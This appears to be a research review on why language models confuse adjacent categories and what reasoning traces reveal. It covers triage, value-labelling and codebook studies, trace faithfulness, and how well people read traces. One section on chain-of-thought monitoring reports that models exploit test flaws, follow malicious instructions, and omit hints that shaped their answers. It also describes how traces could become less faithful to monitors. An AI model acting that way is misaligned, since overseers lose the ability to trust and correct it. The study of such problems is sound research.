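|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking page unchanged | Full | 0.60 | **0.70** | 0.05 |
| Tracking page unchanged | w = 0.7 | **0.60** | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| Card rejected | Full | 0.60 | 0.35 | **2.50** |
| Card rejected | w = 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.35 | **0.77** |

With w = 0.7, the model wrongly keeps "late delivery" when the evidence favours the adjacent label, but it still switches when strong evidence favours the distant label. Although its revision is equally weak in both cases, it makes errors only between adjacent labels.

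In this example, the result holds only if w is between about 0.64 and 0.78. Above that range the model also recognises the lost parcel, and below it the model misses the payment problem too.

A model can also confuse adjacent categories when it revises its premise correctly. If the tracking page favoured "lost parcel" by only 1.5 to 1, a model that updated perfectly would still choose "late delivery", by 0.60 to 0.525, and would be wrong whenever the parcel was lost. Any classifier with incomplete evidence will confuse similar categories more than dissimilar ones. A high share of errors between adjacent categories is therefore weak evidence of early commitment. Changing the first cue or its position is a better test.

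### Emergency triage

Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*. The models had to judge how urgently a hospital patient needs care, using a five-level scale on which level 1 is the most urgent. Most American emergency departments use this scale. A triage conversation opens with the patient's reason for coming, called the chief complaint, and then covers vital signs and medical history.

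The models assigned a level after the first four turns, which contain the complaint, and again after each further quarter of the conversation. The researchers used 425 simulated conversations based on real hospital records, and another 50 that two emergency clinicians wrote. They scored agreement with the correct levels by quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (average squared error in levels) / (average squared error expected by chance)

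A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. An error of two levels counts four times as much as an error of one.

When the models received the complete hospital record at once, they scored between 0.59 and 0.70. Every model scored lower with the conversations, and scores did not improve significantly after the first four turns. The researchers then altered the simulated conversations to find which parts determined the label.

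| Change to the conversation | Effect on agreement with the correct level |
|---|---|
| Delete the opening complaint | Shifted by 0.02 to 0.21 at the first checkpoint, with the shift persisting later |
| Move the complaint to the end | Same as deletion until the last checkpoint, then back to normal |
| Delete the next quarter, the quarter after it, or both | Almost none |
| Shuffle the turns | Shifted for every model at every checkpoint |

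Srirag and colleagues conclude that the models anchor on the chief complaint. The results clearly support the claim that the complaint influences the label most, but they are less clear on whether the models commit early. If models committed to whatever came first, moving the complaint to the end should have left them with a label based on the vital signs and history. Instead, their scores returned to normal. Shuffling the turns still had an effect at the last checkpoint, when the models had seen all the same text, but that may be because a shuffled conversation is harder to follow.

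Each checkpoint was a new prompt, so the models also had no earlier label to stay consistent with. Reasoning was off by default, so they wrote only a label, with no written premise to build on. Their labels were still tied to the complaint, so written reasoning can't be the only cause of the problem. Switching reasoning on slightly helped one small model and made four of the other five worse.

The models could find relevant evidence in the later turns, but this did not improve their labels. Claude and GPT-5.5 both identified the same 3.8 warning signs per case, on average, in the most urgent simulated cases and 1.8 in the least urgent. For the four open-weight models, average surprisal rose by 0.74 to 1.82 from the first checkpoint to the last. Surprisal is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct level, so this rise is equivalent to p falling to between about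 half and a sixth of its original value.

Weak revision, as in the parcel example, can't produce that result, because it slows the move towards the right label but doesn't reverse it. The models may have misinterpreted the later evidence, or that evidence may have increased their confidence in the labels they already favoured. The second possibility is closer to early commitment, but an average can't distinguish between the two.

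In another test, six models and three expert clinicians decided when they had enough information to assign a level. Most models committed a quarter or half of the way through the turns that followed the complaint, while the clinicians tended to wait longer. On the same 50 simulated conversations, the best model scored 0.295 and the clinicians scored 0.887, 0.929 and 0.943. Since the clinicians did so well, the conversations must have contained enough information to assign the right level.

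However, confusion between neighbouring levels cannot fully explain a score as low as 0.295. When all five levels are equally common, the squared error expected by chance is at least 2. A model that was one level off in every case would have an average squared error of 1, and so would score at least 0.5. Many errors must therefore have spanned two levels or more.

The models put most cases in levels 2 and 3, so they rated the least urgent patients two or three levels too urgent. They also agreed with one another more than with the correct labels, so a majority vote among them did not help. The clustering in levels 2 and 3 could come from a general tendency to choose those levels, regardless of the patient's first words.

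### When the first guess steers the questions

The triage models only read conversations, whereas a model that asks its own questions may never receive the evidence against its first guess. In the parcel example, a model whose first guess is "late delivery" might ask when the parcel was due, and the tracking page might never come up.

*CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) studied this in simulated consultations. A model could ask up to 20 questions to identify all of a patient's one to four conditions. None of the six models tested, including GPT-5.6, named the exact set in more than 10% of consultations. Even with the full patient record, the best result was 26%. But a simple statistical classifier recovered 79% to 99% of the sets from the records in one of the two data sources, so those records did contain the answer.

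Models scored lower when they had to ask questions, even for patients with a single condition. In the same data source, Gemini-3.8-Flash identified the exact condition in 76% of these cases when it had the full record, and in 22% when it had to ask. Part of this drop occurred because models often found the right condition but added wrong ones. None of it can come from overlooking a second condition, since these patients had only one.

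One experiment directly tested the effect of the first cue. Each patient had two conditions, and GPT-5.6 interviewed each patient twice, starting once with findings from the first condition and once with findings from the second. Kesmen and colleagues report that the model anchored on whichever condition the opening suggested and kept asking about it. It usually found the other condition only when a finding it already had pointed to it, and further questions mostly added wrong diagnoses. In a separate comparison, GPT-5.6 asked more questions than a decision tree designed to pick the most informative ones, but gained less information.

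Because the patient was the same both times, the comparison is good evidence that the opening directs the model's search. In Jin and colleagues' equation, this would be poor alignment, since the questions don't target what the model still has wrong. Doctors make a similar mistake, called satisfaction of search, when they stop looking after finding one diagnosis. But the model's first diagnosis may be correct even if it misses the second. The experiment shows that an early cue can shape what follows, but it doesn't show that the cue makes models confuse adjacent categories.

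### Whether written reasoning causes the confusion

If writing out the reasoning locks in a first choice, models should classify less accurately when they reason than when they answer directly. Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *TextReasoningBench*, compared the two in nine models. Two of their five datasets have more than two categories: AG News, with four news topics, and TREC, with six types of question. They measured macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each category. F1 combines precision, the share of a model's uses of a label that are right, with recall, the share of true cases that it finds:

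F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives average scores, as percentages, for direct answers and for answers after the prompt "Let's think step by step".

| Models | AG News, direct | AG News, step by step | TREC, direct | TREC, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four small models | 79.0 | 82.5 | 79.4 | 73.2 |
| Five large models | 85.5 | 86.3 | 87.7 | 88.7 |

Reasoning lowered every small model's score on TREC but raised it on AG News. Large models' scores changed little on either dataset. So written reasoning can make classification worse, but not consistently enough to be a general explanation.

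In individual examples, reasoning also introduced some errors and corrected others. When classifying a question about which American river is known as the Big Muddy, one model correctly answered "location" but changed to "entity" after reasoning. For a question about the deepest lake in the United States, reasoning changed a wrong "entity" to the right "location". Guo and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate types of error and do not report whether reasoning increased confusion between similar categories more than other errors.

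Making a model consider several lines of reasoning before it chooses should reduce early commitment. Tree-of-thought prompting, which does this, lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on AG News from 82.8 to 48.0 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 81.5 to 65.4, but it nearly doubled Qwen3-8B's score on an irony detection test. Other problems with the method could have caused the large losses, but they don't support the idea that early commitment was the main cause of the original errors.

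### What a trace settles and what it leaves open

In the parcel example, the model's second choice is the right one, so it matters whether reasoning affects the order of the runners-up as well as the top label. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by giving each of seven reasoning models the others' reasoning traces. Most of the questions asked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each question, so the researchers knew how close the human vote was.

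They then calculated how much the trace and the model that read it each contributed to the variation in results. On one of the three question sets, the trace accounted for 99.5% of the variation in accuracy. But it accounted for only 13.1% of the variation in how well the model's ranking of the labels matched the human ranking, while the model reading it accounted for 71.1%. The written reasoning determined which label came first but had much less influence on the order of the rest.

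For the same question set, the researchers also cut the traces into ten parts and repeated the analysis after each part. The trace's share of the variation in accuracy was 4.3% after the fifth part, 65.2% after the ninth and 99.5% at the end. The low share after the fifth part counts against the idea that the opening of a trace fixes the answer for any model that continues from it. But as Chen and colleagues point out, a trace usually ends by stating its conclusion, which would produce a late jump. The model that wrote the trace may also have settled on its answer earlier, as studies of the commitment boundary found in some cases.

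After reasoning, top-label accuracy fell in five of the seven models on this question set but rose in all seven on the other two sets.

### Shifted thresholds

A model can also confuse adjacent categories because it sets the thresholds between them incorrectly. For example, it might rank patients correctly by urgency but set the threshold for each level too low. It would then place every patient just below the correct threshold one level too high, whatever the first cue was.

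In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) tested how well chatbots judge the urgency of psychiatric problems on a four-level scale from routine care to immediate assessment. Each of 112 cases reached the chatbot in a single message with all the relevant facts, so no later turn could contradict a first impression. Of the 786 errors, 94.9% were one level off, compared with the little over half expected if the wrong labels had been spread evenly over the other levels.

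The direction of the errors is more informative. The chatbots rated the case as too urgent in 763 of the 786 errors. A shifted threshold for urgency would explain this, because it pushes all ratings the same way. If the chatbots were instead failing to revise a first impression, they should rate some cases as too urgent and others as not urgent enough, depending on the first cue, unless nearly every message opened with its most alarming detail.

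Two further results support the threshold explanation. The chatbots ranked the cases by urgency in a similar way, even though their accuracy ranged from 42.0% to 71.8%, and in a statistical model, their thresholds accounted for most of the differences between them. The researchers then worked out a rule for each chatbot that relabelled its answers, and applied these rules to new messages describing the same cases in different words. Accuracy improved, and the chatbots recognised just as many emergencies. Weilnhammer and colleagues caution that this does not show the rules would work for new cases.

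Some of the errors may also reflect ambiguity in the cases. Two clinicians rating the same case agreed 63.1% of the time on average, and less often for the two middle levels. But even where at least three quarters of the clinicians agreed, the chatbots were least accurate on cases that needed assessment within a week, the second-lowest level. Disagreement among clinicians therefore doesn't explain all of the chatbots' difficulty with these cases.

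### Confusions that run one way

Thresholds on a scale can't explain errors between categories that have no single order. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) studied such categories, the ten basic human values defined by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The values form a circle, with compatible ones side by side. For example, benevolence, which is concern for people close to us, lies next to universalism, which is concern for all people and nature. Twenty models had to name the main value in each of 1,000 short Russian texts, then give a second and a third choice.

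The models' first choice was right 68.3% of the time, and the right value was among their three choices 89.2% of the time. In 50.9% of errors, the first choice was a neighbour of the right value on the circle, compared with the 24.4% that the researchers estimated would result from each model's general preference for certain labels. After these neighbour errors, the right value was the second or third choice 87.5% of the time, compared with 47.2% after other errors. The models therefore often chose values from the right region of the circle but ranked them in the wrong order, as in the parcel example.

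Several confusions ran mostly in one direction.

| Correct value → value chosen | Share of texts | Share in the reverse direction |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism → benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Conformity → security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition → conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |
| Stimulation → hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |

A model that reads a demand for equal access as a story about charity, for instance, would mislabel universalism as benevolence. Early commitment could produce such one-way errors if the model starts from a strong default and revises too little. But the prompt asked for the three labels before a short rationale, so the written rationale can't have caused the choice of labels.

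Unclear definitions are at least as plausible a cause of these confusions as early commitment. The models received only the names of the values, whereas the human annotators also had definitions and examples. The size and even the direction of some confusions depended on the model. SOLAR-10.7B labelled 71% of the hedonism texts as stimulation, while Granite-3.3-8B labelled 66% of the stimulation texts as hedonism. Both models read the same texts, so they must have differed in how they understood the labels or in which one they chose by default.

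Disputed reference labels don't explain the main pattern. All eight confusions that recurred across models remained when Chetvergov and colleagues used only the 611 texts whose reference labels both human annotators had confirmed.

### Unclear rules and disputed labels

A more direct test is to change the definitions while keeping the texts and the model the same. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) did this with codebooks, the written rules researchers use to sort texts into categories. One codebook divides news reports of political violence in Pakistan into twelve types. Llama-3.3-70B labelled 30% of the reports in the "other" category as assassinations.

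Some of these confusions came from the codebook. Its definition of assassination required deliberate targeting, but a note extended the label to bodies found with bullet wounds. Tai and Li rewrote the note to require evidence of targeting and made the rule for "other" more specific. On 1,045 new reports, the F1 score rose from 0.429 to 0.535 for "other" and from 0.725 to 0.771 for riots, although they had not changed the rule for riots.

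The first cue in each report was the same before and after the revision, so the rules must have caused some of the errors. Gemma-4-31B had trouble with the same boundary, and its score for "other" rose by 0.052 with the rules revised for Llama. But Llama's score was still low after the revision, so there may be other causes.

Some boundaries between categories depend on the model as well as the rules. The second codebook sorts politicians' statements about European summits by who gets credit or blame. A revision designed for Gemma raised Gemma's score by 0.044 on statements that share credit, but lowered Llama's by 0.029.

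Reference labels can be inconsistent too. The violence dataset has almost identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses, with the victims labelled as civilians in some and as combatants in others. A model that treated all these reports alike would appear to confuse two neighbouring categories. Human coders also rely on knowledge that isn't in the written rules. The original team for the summit codebook reached an agreement score of 0.78 after training and discussion, but independent coders who used only the published text reached about 0.43.

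Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, tried to measure how many errors come from the task itself. They call an error of one level a boundary error and a larger one a conceptual error. For each type, they compared a model's error rate m with the rate h of two graduate students who labelled up to 40 examples per task:

errors due to the task = m × h / (h + m)

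Xu and colleagues attributed the remaining errors to the model. On four education tasks, such as rating the grammar of sentences, GPT-5 made fewer errors than GPT-3.5, but the part due to the task changed by less than one percentage point. That part also stayed about the same with different prompts, including one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. They conclude that better models and prompts can do little about ambiguity in the task.

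Much of this stability comes from the formula. If people make errors 10% of the time and a model's rate falls from 30% to 20%, the errors attributed to the task fall only from 7.5% to 6.7%, while those attributed to the model fall from 22.5% to 13.3%. The formula gives this result whatever caused the improvement. It also attributes only half of a model's errors to the task when the model and the people have equal error rates. The human test still shows that careful readers make boundary errors on these tasks, but it doesn't reliably show how many of a model's errors have the same cause.

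### An experiment that would separate the explanations

These studies show that shifted thresholds and unclear rules cause some confusions between adjacent categories, and that the first cue can largely determine a label or influence which questions a model asks. None of them shows that a model confused two adjacent categories because it had already written down the wrong one.

To test whether early commitment explains these confusions, researchers would need clear definitions of the categories and cases on which experts agree. The model would read the first half of the facts, reason about them in writing and give a provisional label. In one condition, it would then receive the other half and continue from its own reasoning. In the other, the researchers would delete that reasoning and the provisional label, and the model would start again with all the facts in the same order. The researchers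 would also reverse the order of the facts, so that the first half favoured one label in some runs and the adjacent one in others.

They could then estimate the weight w from the parcel example. For two labels A and B, the odds should change as follows:

ln(score of B / score of A) after = ln(score of B / score of A) before + w × ln(strength of evidence for B over A)

If written commitment causes the problem, w should be clearly lower when the model continues from its own reasoning than when it starts over. The same cases could also test the other explanations.

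| Explanation | Reversing the facts | Deleting the model's reasoning | Adjusting the thresholds | Clarifying the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment to written reasoning | Errors follow the first cue | Fewer neighbour errors | Little change | Little change |
| Too much weight on whatever comes first | Errors follow the first cue | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Too much weight on one fact, wherever it appears | Little change | Little change | Little change | Little change |
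| Shifted thresholds | Little change | Little change | Fewer neighbour errors | Possibly fewer |
| Unclear definitions | Little change | Little change | Possibly fewer | Fewer neighbour errors |

A test would also need cases that strongly favour a distant label, because the mechanism predicts that the model will still get most of those right. The 50 triage conversations that the clinicians labelled would be a good starting point, since their labels almost always matched the reference levels. But with five levels, that is only about ten cases per level, and a reliable comparison of neighbouring levels would need many more.

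## What a reader can and cannot infer from a visible reasoning trace

Researchers can delete a model's reasoning, reverse the order of the facts and repeat a question hundreds of times. But a user usually has one reasoning trace, or a company's summary of it, and has to decide whether to believe the answer. How much the trace helps depends on what the user wants to know.

### Three separate questions

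A reader can ask whether a reasoning trace influenced the answer, whether it reports what produced the answer, and whether the trace itself is correct. Any one of these can be true while the other two are false, though people often treat them as one question.

The text in a reasoning trace can influence a model's answer even if it is wrong or doesn't describe what caused the answer. When Mendi and Bent replaced a model's reasoning with meaningless filler, many of its decisions changed.

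Text can also accurately report why a model gave an answer even when the reasoning is wrong and the text didn't influence the answer. Suppose a model immediately answers the baker problem with 0 because it took both shares as shares of all 80 rolls. It then explains that half of the rolls plus three quarters of the rolls is more than the baker had. This explanation gives the model's real reason, but the reasoning is wrong, and the model wrote it too late to affect the answer.

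A reasoning trace can be correct without affecting the model's answer or showing how the model reached it. For example, a model that memorised the answer 10 to a problem during training could write a perfect derivation first, but it would have answered 10 whatever the derivation contained.

Each question needs its own test. To test whether the text influences the answer, researchers change the text and see whether the answer changes. To test whether the text reports what caused the answer, they change a suspected cause and see whether the text mentions it. Readers without access to the model can test only correctness, by comparing each step with the question and with earlier steps.

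The first two questions can have different answers when an error propagates. In the baker's trace, the misreading in line 1 leads to the answer 0, so the text did influence the answer. Lines 2 to 4 show how the model got from the misreading to 100 rolls. But nothing in the trace explains why the model dropped the words "of the rest". It may have learned from many similar problems in which both shares referred to the total, or it may have given those words too little weight. Line 1 would look the same in both cases, so a reader who finds the wrong premise there still can't tell why the model adopted it or whether it would do so again.

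### Causes that a trace leaves out

Researchers seldom know why a model adopted a premise, so they usually study the causes a model leaves out of its explanation by introducing one themselves. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 by adding misleading features to prompts, such as a pattern in the positions of the right answers. These features changed the models' answers without appearing in their explanations.

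Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Traces that left out the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it.

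Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. It was lowest, at 35.5%, for hints that made the model appear to have given the answer already, a situation similar to early commitment.

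These rates determine how strongly a trace that doesn't mention a hint suggests that the model didn't use it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a hint caused an answer, and that models never attribute an answer to a hint they didn't use. If a model acknowledges 25% of the hints it uses, a trace that doesn't mention the hint lowers the chance only to 43%, so the reader learns little from it. For a model that acknowledges 89.9%, the chance falls to 9%.

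The rates are also uncertain. In earlier work on the same 10,276 cases, Young found that three ways of classifying the traces gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. In a keyword count, about 87.5% of the traces acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. The first figure may be too high, because a model can mention a hint without admitting that it relied on it. Still, someone who reads only the final answer will miss many of the acknowledgements.

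Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a trace can omit a hint and still be faithful. A short text has to leave out much of what happened in the model, so an omission may make the trace incomplete rather than false. In some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know why the model adopted a premise, because an incomplete trace may omit the reason.

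Hints are also an easy case because they appear in the prompt, where a model can point to them. A misreading may instead come from a learned habit that the model cannot describe.

### Mismatches between the text and the model's answer

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared the written reasoning of nine open-weight models with their internal signals at every step, using seven benchmarks. They used the logit lens, which converts a model's activations partway through its layers into probabilities for the next token. They treated a model as committed when the correct answer's probability exceeded 0.3, and checked whether that answer had already appeared in the trace. The two measures agreed at 61.9% of steps on average.

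The researchers sorted 168,302 mismatches into five categories.

| Category | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulated steps | The signal hardly changes during a mismatch | 58.0% |
| Hidden reasoning | The signal jumps, but the answer stated in the text does not change | 19.9% |
| Contradictory states | The signal and the text disagree strongly | 15.5% |
| Silent error correction | A run of disagreement ends in agreement | 5.2% |
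| Premature convergence | The signal settles on the answer at least two steps before the text states it | 1.4% |

The most common category resembles performative reasoning, in which a model keeps writing out deliberation after its answer has settled. Two experiments support this reading. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher when a trace was cut at a purely confabulated step than at a random step, and replacing the text of purely confabulated steps barely changed accuracy.

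The study can't show how often models commit early to an error, because the signal tracks only the correct answer. If a model settles on 0 for the baker problem and never considers the correct answer, 10, the signal stays low and 10 never appears in the text. The signal and the text agree at every step, so the trace counts as perfectly aligned.

The low figure for premature convergence therefore does not measure how often models make early mistakes. It also counts events rather than traces, so one early convergence counts once even if the model then writes dozens of confabulated steps. The figure for silent error correction can include runs of disagreement that ended without any error having occurred. The categories also overlap, and in one large sample 68.4% of the mismatched steps met the criteria for more than one.

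Li and colleagues also asked three language models to classify the mismatches from the text alone. The three agreed well with one another, but they labelled 82% of the cases as premature convergence, the rarest category according to the internal signals. Readers who agree about a trace can therefore still be wrong about what happened in the model that produced it.

### The case for reading traces

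An incomplete trace can still be useful. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues this for monitors, automated systems that read traces and flag signs of misbehaviour. Models that exploit a flaw in a test or follow a malicious instruction have often written openly that they were doing so. A monitor that catches some of these cases is worth having alongside other safeguards.

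A model may reason openly simply because it tends to write down its reasoning, or because it needs to. The need comes from how a transformer works. While it computes one token, information passes up through the layers and can't return to lower ones. To use a result from the upper layers as input for further work in the lower layers, the model has to write a token and read it back. A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text.

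This argument doesn't guarantee that people can understand the text, or that all the relevant reasoning appears in it. Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity to monitor models' reasoning fragile because developers could easily lose it. More reinforcement learning might make traces drift away from ordinary language, training models to produce traces that look good might make the traces less faithful to the actual reasoning, and new model designs might let models reason without writing their steps down.

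*CoT Monitoring Still Only Breaks on Simple Tasks* (Dhoot, 2026) tested the argument from need on 11 models, repeating an experiment previously run on Google's Gemini models. Some hints stated a wrong answer directly, while others encoded it in a calculation, such as adding numbers that stood for letters and taking the remainder after division by four. Models followed simple hints without mentioning them 3 to 38 percentage points more often than they chose the same options with no hint. With encoded hints, the largest increase was 5 points. When models did use an encoded hint, they generally wrote out the calculation.

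The result fits the argument, but models may also have ignored the encoded hints because decoding them took too much work. A task that requires written steps from one model may not require them from a stronger one. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could multiply large numbers without written steps, while most of the other models couldn't.

Boppana and colleagues similarly found that the text tracked a model's internal answer more closely on hard science questions than on easy recall. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that the text and the signal agreed less on tasks where reasoning improved accuracy more (a correlation of −0.42). That result depended heavily on one planning benchmark, and a rank-based correlation was not statistically significant. The two findings are also compatible, because a trace may contain work that the model needs and still state the answer several steps after the model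 has reached it internally.

Jia and Mu raise a different problem for monitoring. On easy tasks, models often ignored a planted error, so the written reasoning revealed little about how they got the answer. On hard tasks, they followed the error more often, and the error had already spread to later steps by the time a monitor could react.

This is a serious problem for a system that has to stop an AI agent before it acts. It's less serious for someone checking a finished answer, who can go back to the first wrong line. A reader has the best chance of finding an error that the model followed, because the error is in the text and the answer depends on it. For example, a reader can see that line 1 of the baker's trace differs from the question, even if the trace isn't faithful.

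### How people read traces

People can find errors in reasoning traces, but they find some kinds more often than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one moral judgment each, with a picture and a model's reasoning that was either sound or contained an error the researchers had introduced. Readers reported an error in 69.0% of traces with a contradiction, 66.3% of those with an invented detail and 39.4% of those with a missing premise. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the sound traces, so the true detection rates are lower than these figures.

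Missing premises are a particular concern because the baker's misreading consists of three missing words. The readers also trusted a model more, and were less likely to report an error, when they agreed with its verdict. Compared with neutral wording, confident wording reduced their odds of reporting an error by about 39%, but it didn't change how much they said they trusted the model.

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six ways of presenting reasoning. Fifty people looked for errors in traces that GPT-5 had written, some of which the researchers had altered. The table covers the three most popular formats.

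| Format | Chosen as favourite | Errors reported in correct traces | Altered step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |

Plain steps worked best, although slightly more people preferred a plan. The differences are uncertain because each format received at most 50 judgments, split between correct and altered traces. The formats also didn't cover the same errors, since only two of the six formats included altered factual questions. The 95.5% figure is weak evidence about real reasoning traces, because the tested traces had about four steps and one planted error, while a reasoning model may write thousands of words.

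In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) surveyed nine experienced users about longer traces. Some started with the plan, some looked for key assumptions, and one looked for repetition as a sign of difficulty. Several found the traces too long, and four could not connect conclusions to their premises when the model had corrected itself or changed direction. Open correction may therefore help the model but make its trace harder to check. The researchers built a tool that links each step to its premises, searches the web for evidence and checks the logic with a solver. In interviews, 16 people said it helped them find errors and their causes. But a solver that checks only whether a step follows from its premises would still accept lines 2 to 4 of the baker's trace.

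A summary of a reasoning trace is easier to read than the full trace, as *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) found for DeepSeek-R1, but it may leave out the line where the error began.

Readers are even worse at identifying which steps influenced others. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) deleted single sentences from traces and had the models rewrite a later sentence. Eighty people then tried to identify which of four deletions had changed the later sentence. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

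In one example, a model had written that each sprint was 60 metres. Deleting an earlier sentence that gave this distance didn't change the statement, presumably because the question also gave it, but deleting "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" did. The test measures what triggers a particular sentence more than which facts support a conclusion. Readers may therefore follow an argument well and still fail the test, but they can't assume that the model reached its conclusion through that argument.

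### Explanations that come with a label

In classification, the wording of an explanation can help identify wrong labels. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026), Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues had four models label six kinds of teaching move in teachers' remarks from mathematics lessons, giving a brief reason whenever they found one. They then trained a simple classifier on the words in about 80% of the 30,300 reasons. On the rest, it predicted whether a label was right with 81.1% accuracy.

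Explanations for wrong labels, which were all false positives, contained more hedging words such as "might" and "could", and more words such as "think" and "realize", than explanations for correct labels. They were also longer for most of the six teacher moves. The exception was asking students to respond to a classmate's idea, where a correct explanation has to describe several people. Words such as "but" and "however" were about equally common in explanations for correct and wrong labels.

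The models gave these short justifications with a label, so the results may not apply to long reasoning traces. Hedging words also don't always show doubt. In one wrong explanation, a model wrote that a measurement "might not be the whole volume", but the hedge described the student's problem, not the model's confidence. Some of the classifier's accuracy may come from recognising which move the explanation describes, since models label some moves more accurately than others. Classifiers trained on a single move did much worse on two of the harder moves, with F1 scores of 0.46 and 0.48.

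The content of an explanation can be more useful than its tone. Two similar categories are "restating", which means repeating a student's words exactly, and "revoicing", which means paraphrasing them. One model chose "restating" but explained that the teacher had changed the words, which matches the definition of "revoicing". A reader can catch this error by comparing the explanation with the definitions, without knowing how the model reached its answer.

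### Common signs and better checks

Fluency is very weak evidence that a trace is correct. After a wrong premise, each line may still follow smoothly from the one before, and confident wording makes readers less likely to look for errors. A better check is to list the facts that would change the answer and look for where the trace uses each one. In the baker example, the reader would look for "of the rest", and in the car-wash question that Jo studied, for where the car is. This check targets missing premises, which readers overlook most often.

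The word "wait" in a trace is weak evidence that the model revised anything. A reader can compare the answers before and after the word, then look at what the model re-examined. To find the misreading in line 1 of the baker's trace, the model has to go back to the question, because rechecking the multiplication in line 3 will not reveal it.

A long trace suggests that the model found the question hard. Wrong traces tend to be longer than right ones, and in Yanda Chen's study, traces that left out a hint were longer than those that mentioned it. But von Recum and colleagues found that models also write more when they recover from an error, so a reader can't tell a repaired trace from a failed one by its length. Comparing several attempts at the same question removes much of the effect of difficulty.

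A reader can also ask the question again in a new session, without the old trace. Jia and Mu avoided this in their experiment because it lets the model work out the answer afresh, but a reader wants it to do that. If the new answer differs, at least one answer is wrong, and the reader can look for the first line where the traces disagree about the question. If the answer is the same, the old trace probably wasn't its only cause, but the model may have made the same mistake twice.

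A late reversal shows that the model could still change its answer, but not that the new answer is better. In Jo's experiment, longer reasoning may occasionally have overridden a wrong default. In the hydrogen problem described earlier, however, the model had the right wavelength and then rejected it. A reader can judge a reversal by finding the reason for it and checking that reason separately. A fact from the question that the model had missed is a better reason than the result looking strange.

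If a question contains several pieces of evidence, the reader can reorder them and ask again in a new session. If the answer follows whichever fact comes first, the model is giving too much weight to the order. If the answer stays the same, order is probably not the problem, but the model may still rely too heavily on one fact wherever it appears, as the triage models did with the patient's main complaint.

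Agreement across samples shows that an answer is stable. Thoria and colleagues found that it was a useful guide to correctness on graduate-level science questions, but it fails when every attempt starts from the same misreading. In Jo's experiment, nearly every response recommended walking to the car wash. Telling the model that the car was parked in the user's driveway did not fix this, and requiring an answer format with a slot for the recommended action made every response wrong. More samples can reduce only errors that vary from one attempt to the next.

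To test a shared premise, the reader can ask about it separately in a new session, with a question such as "Does the afternoon share refer to all 80 rolls or to those left at noon?" ChatGPT and GPT-4 rejected most of their own false claims when Zhang and colleagues asked about them this way. This works best when the claim takes one step to check. It is less reliable for a long solution, because the small models that Tsui tested rarely corrected errors they had made themselves, even when those errors appeared in a user's message.
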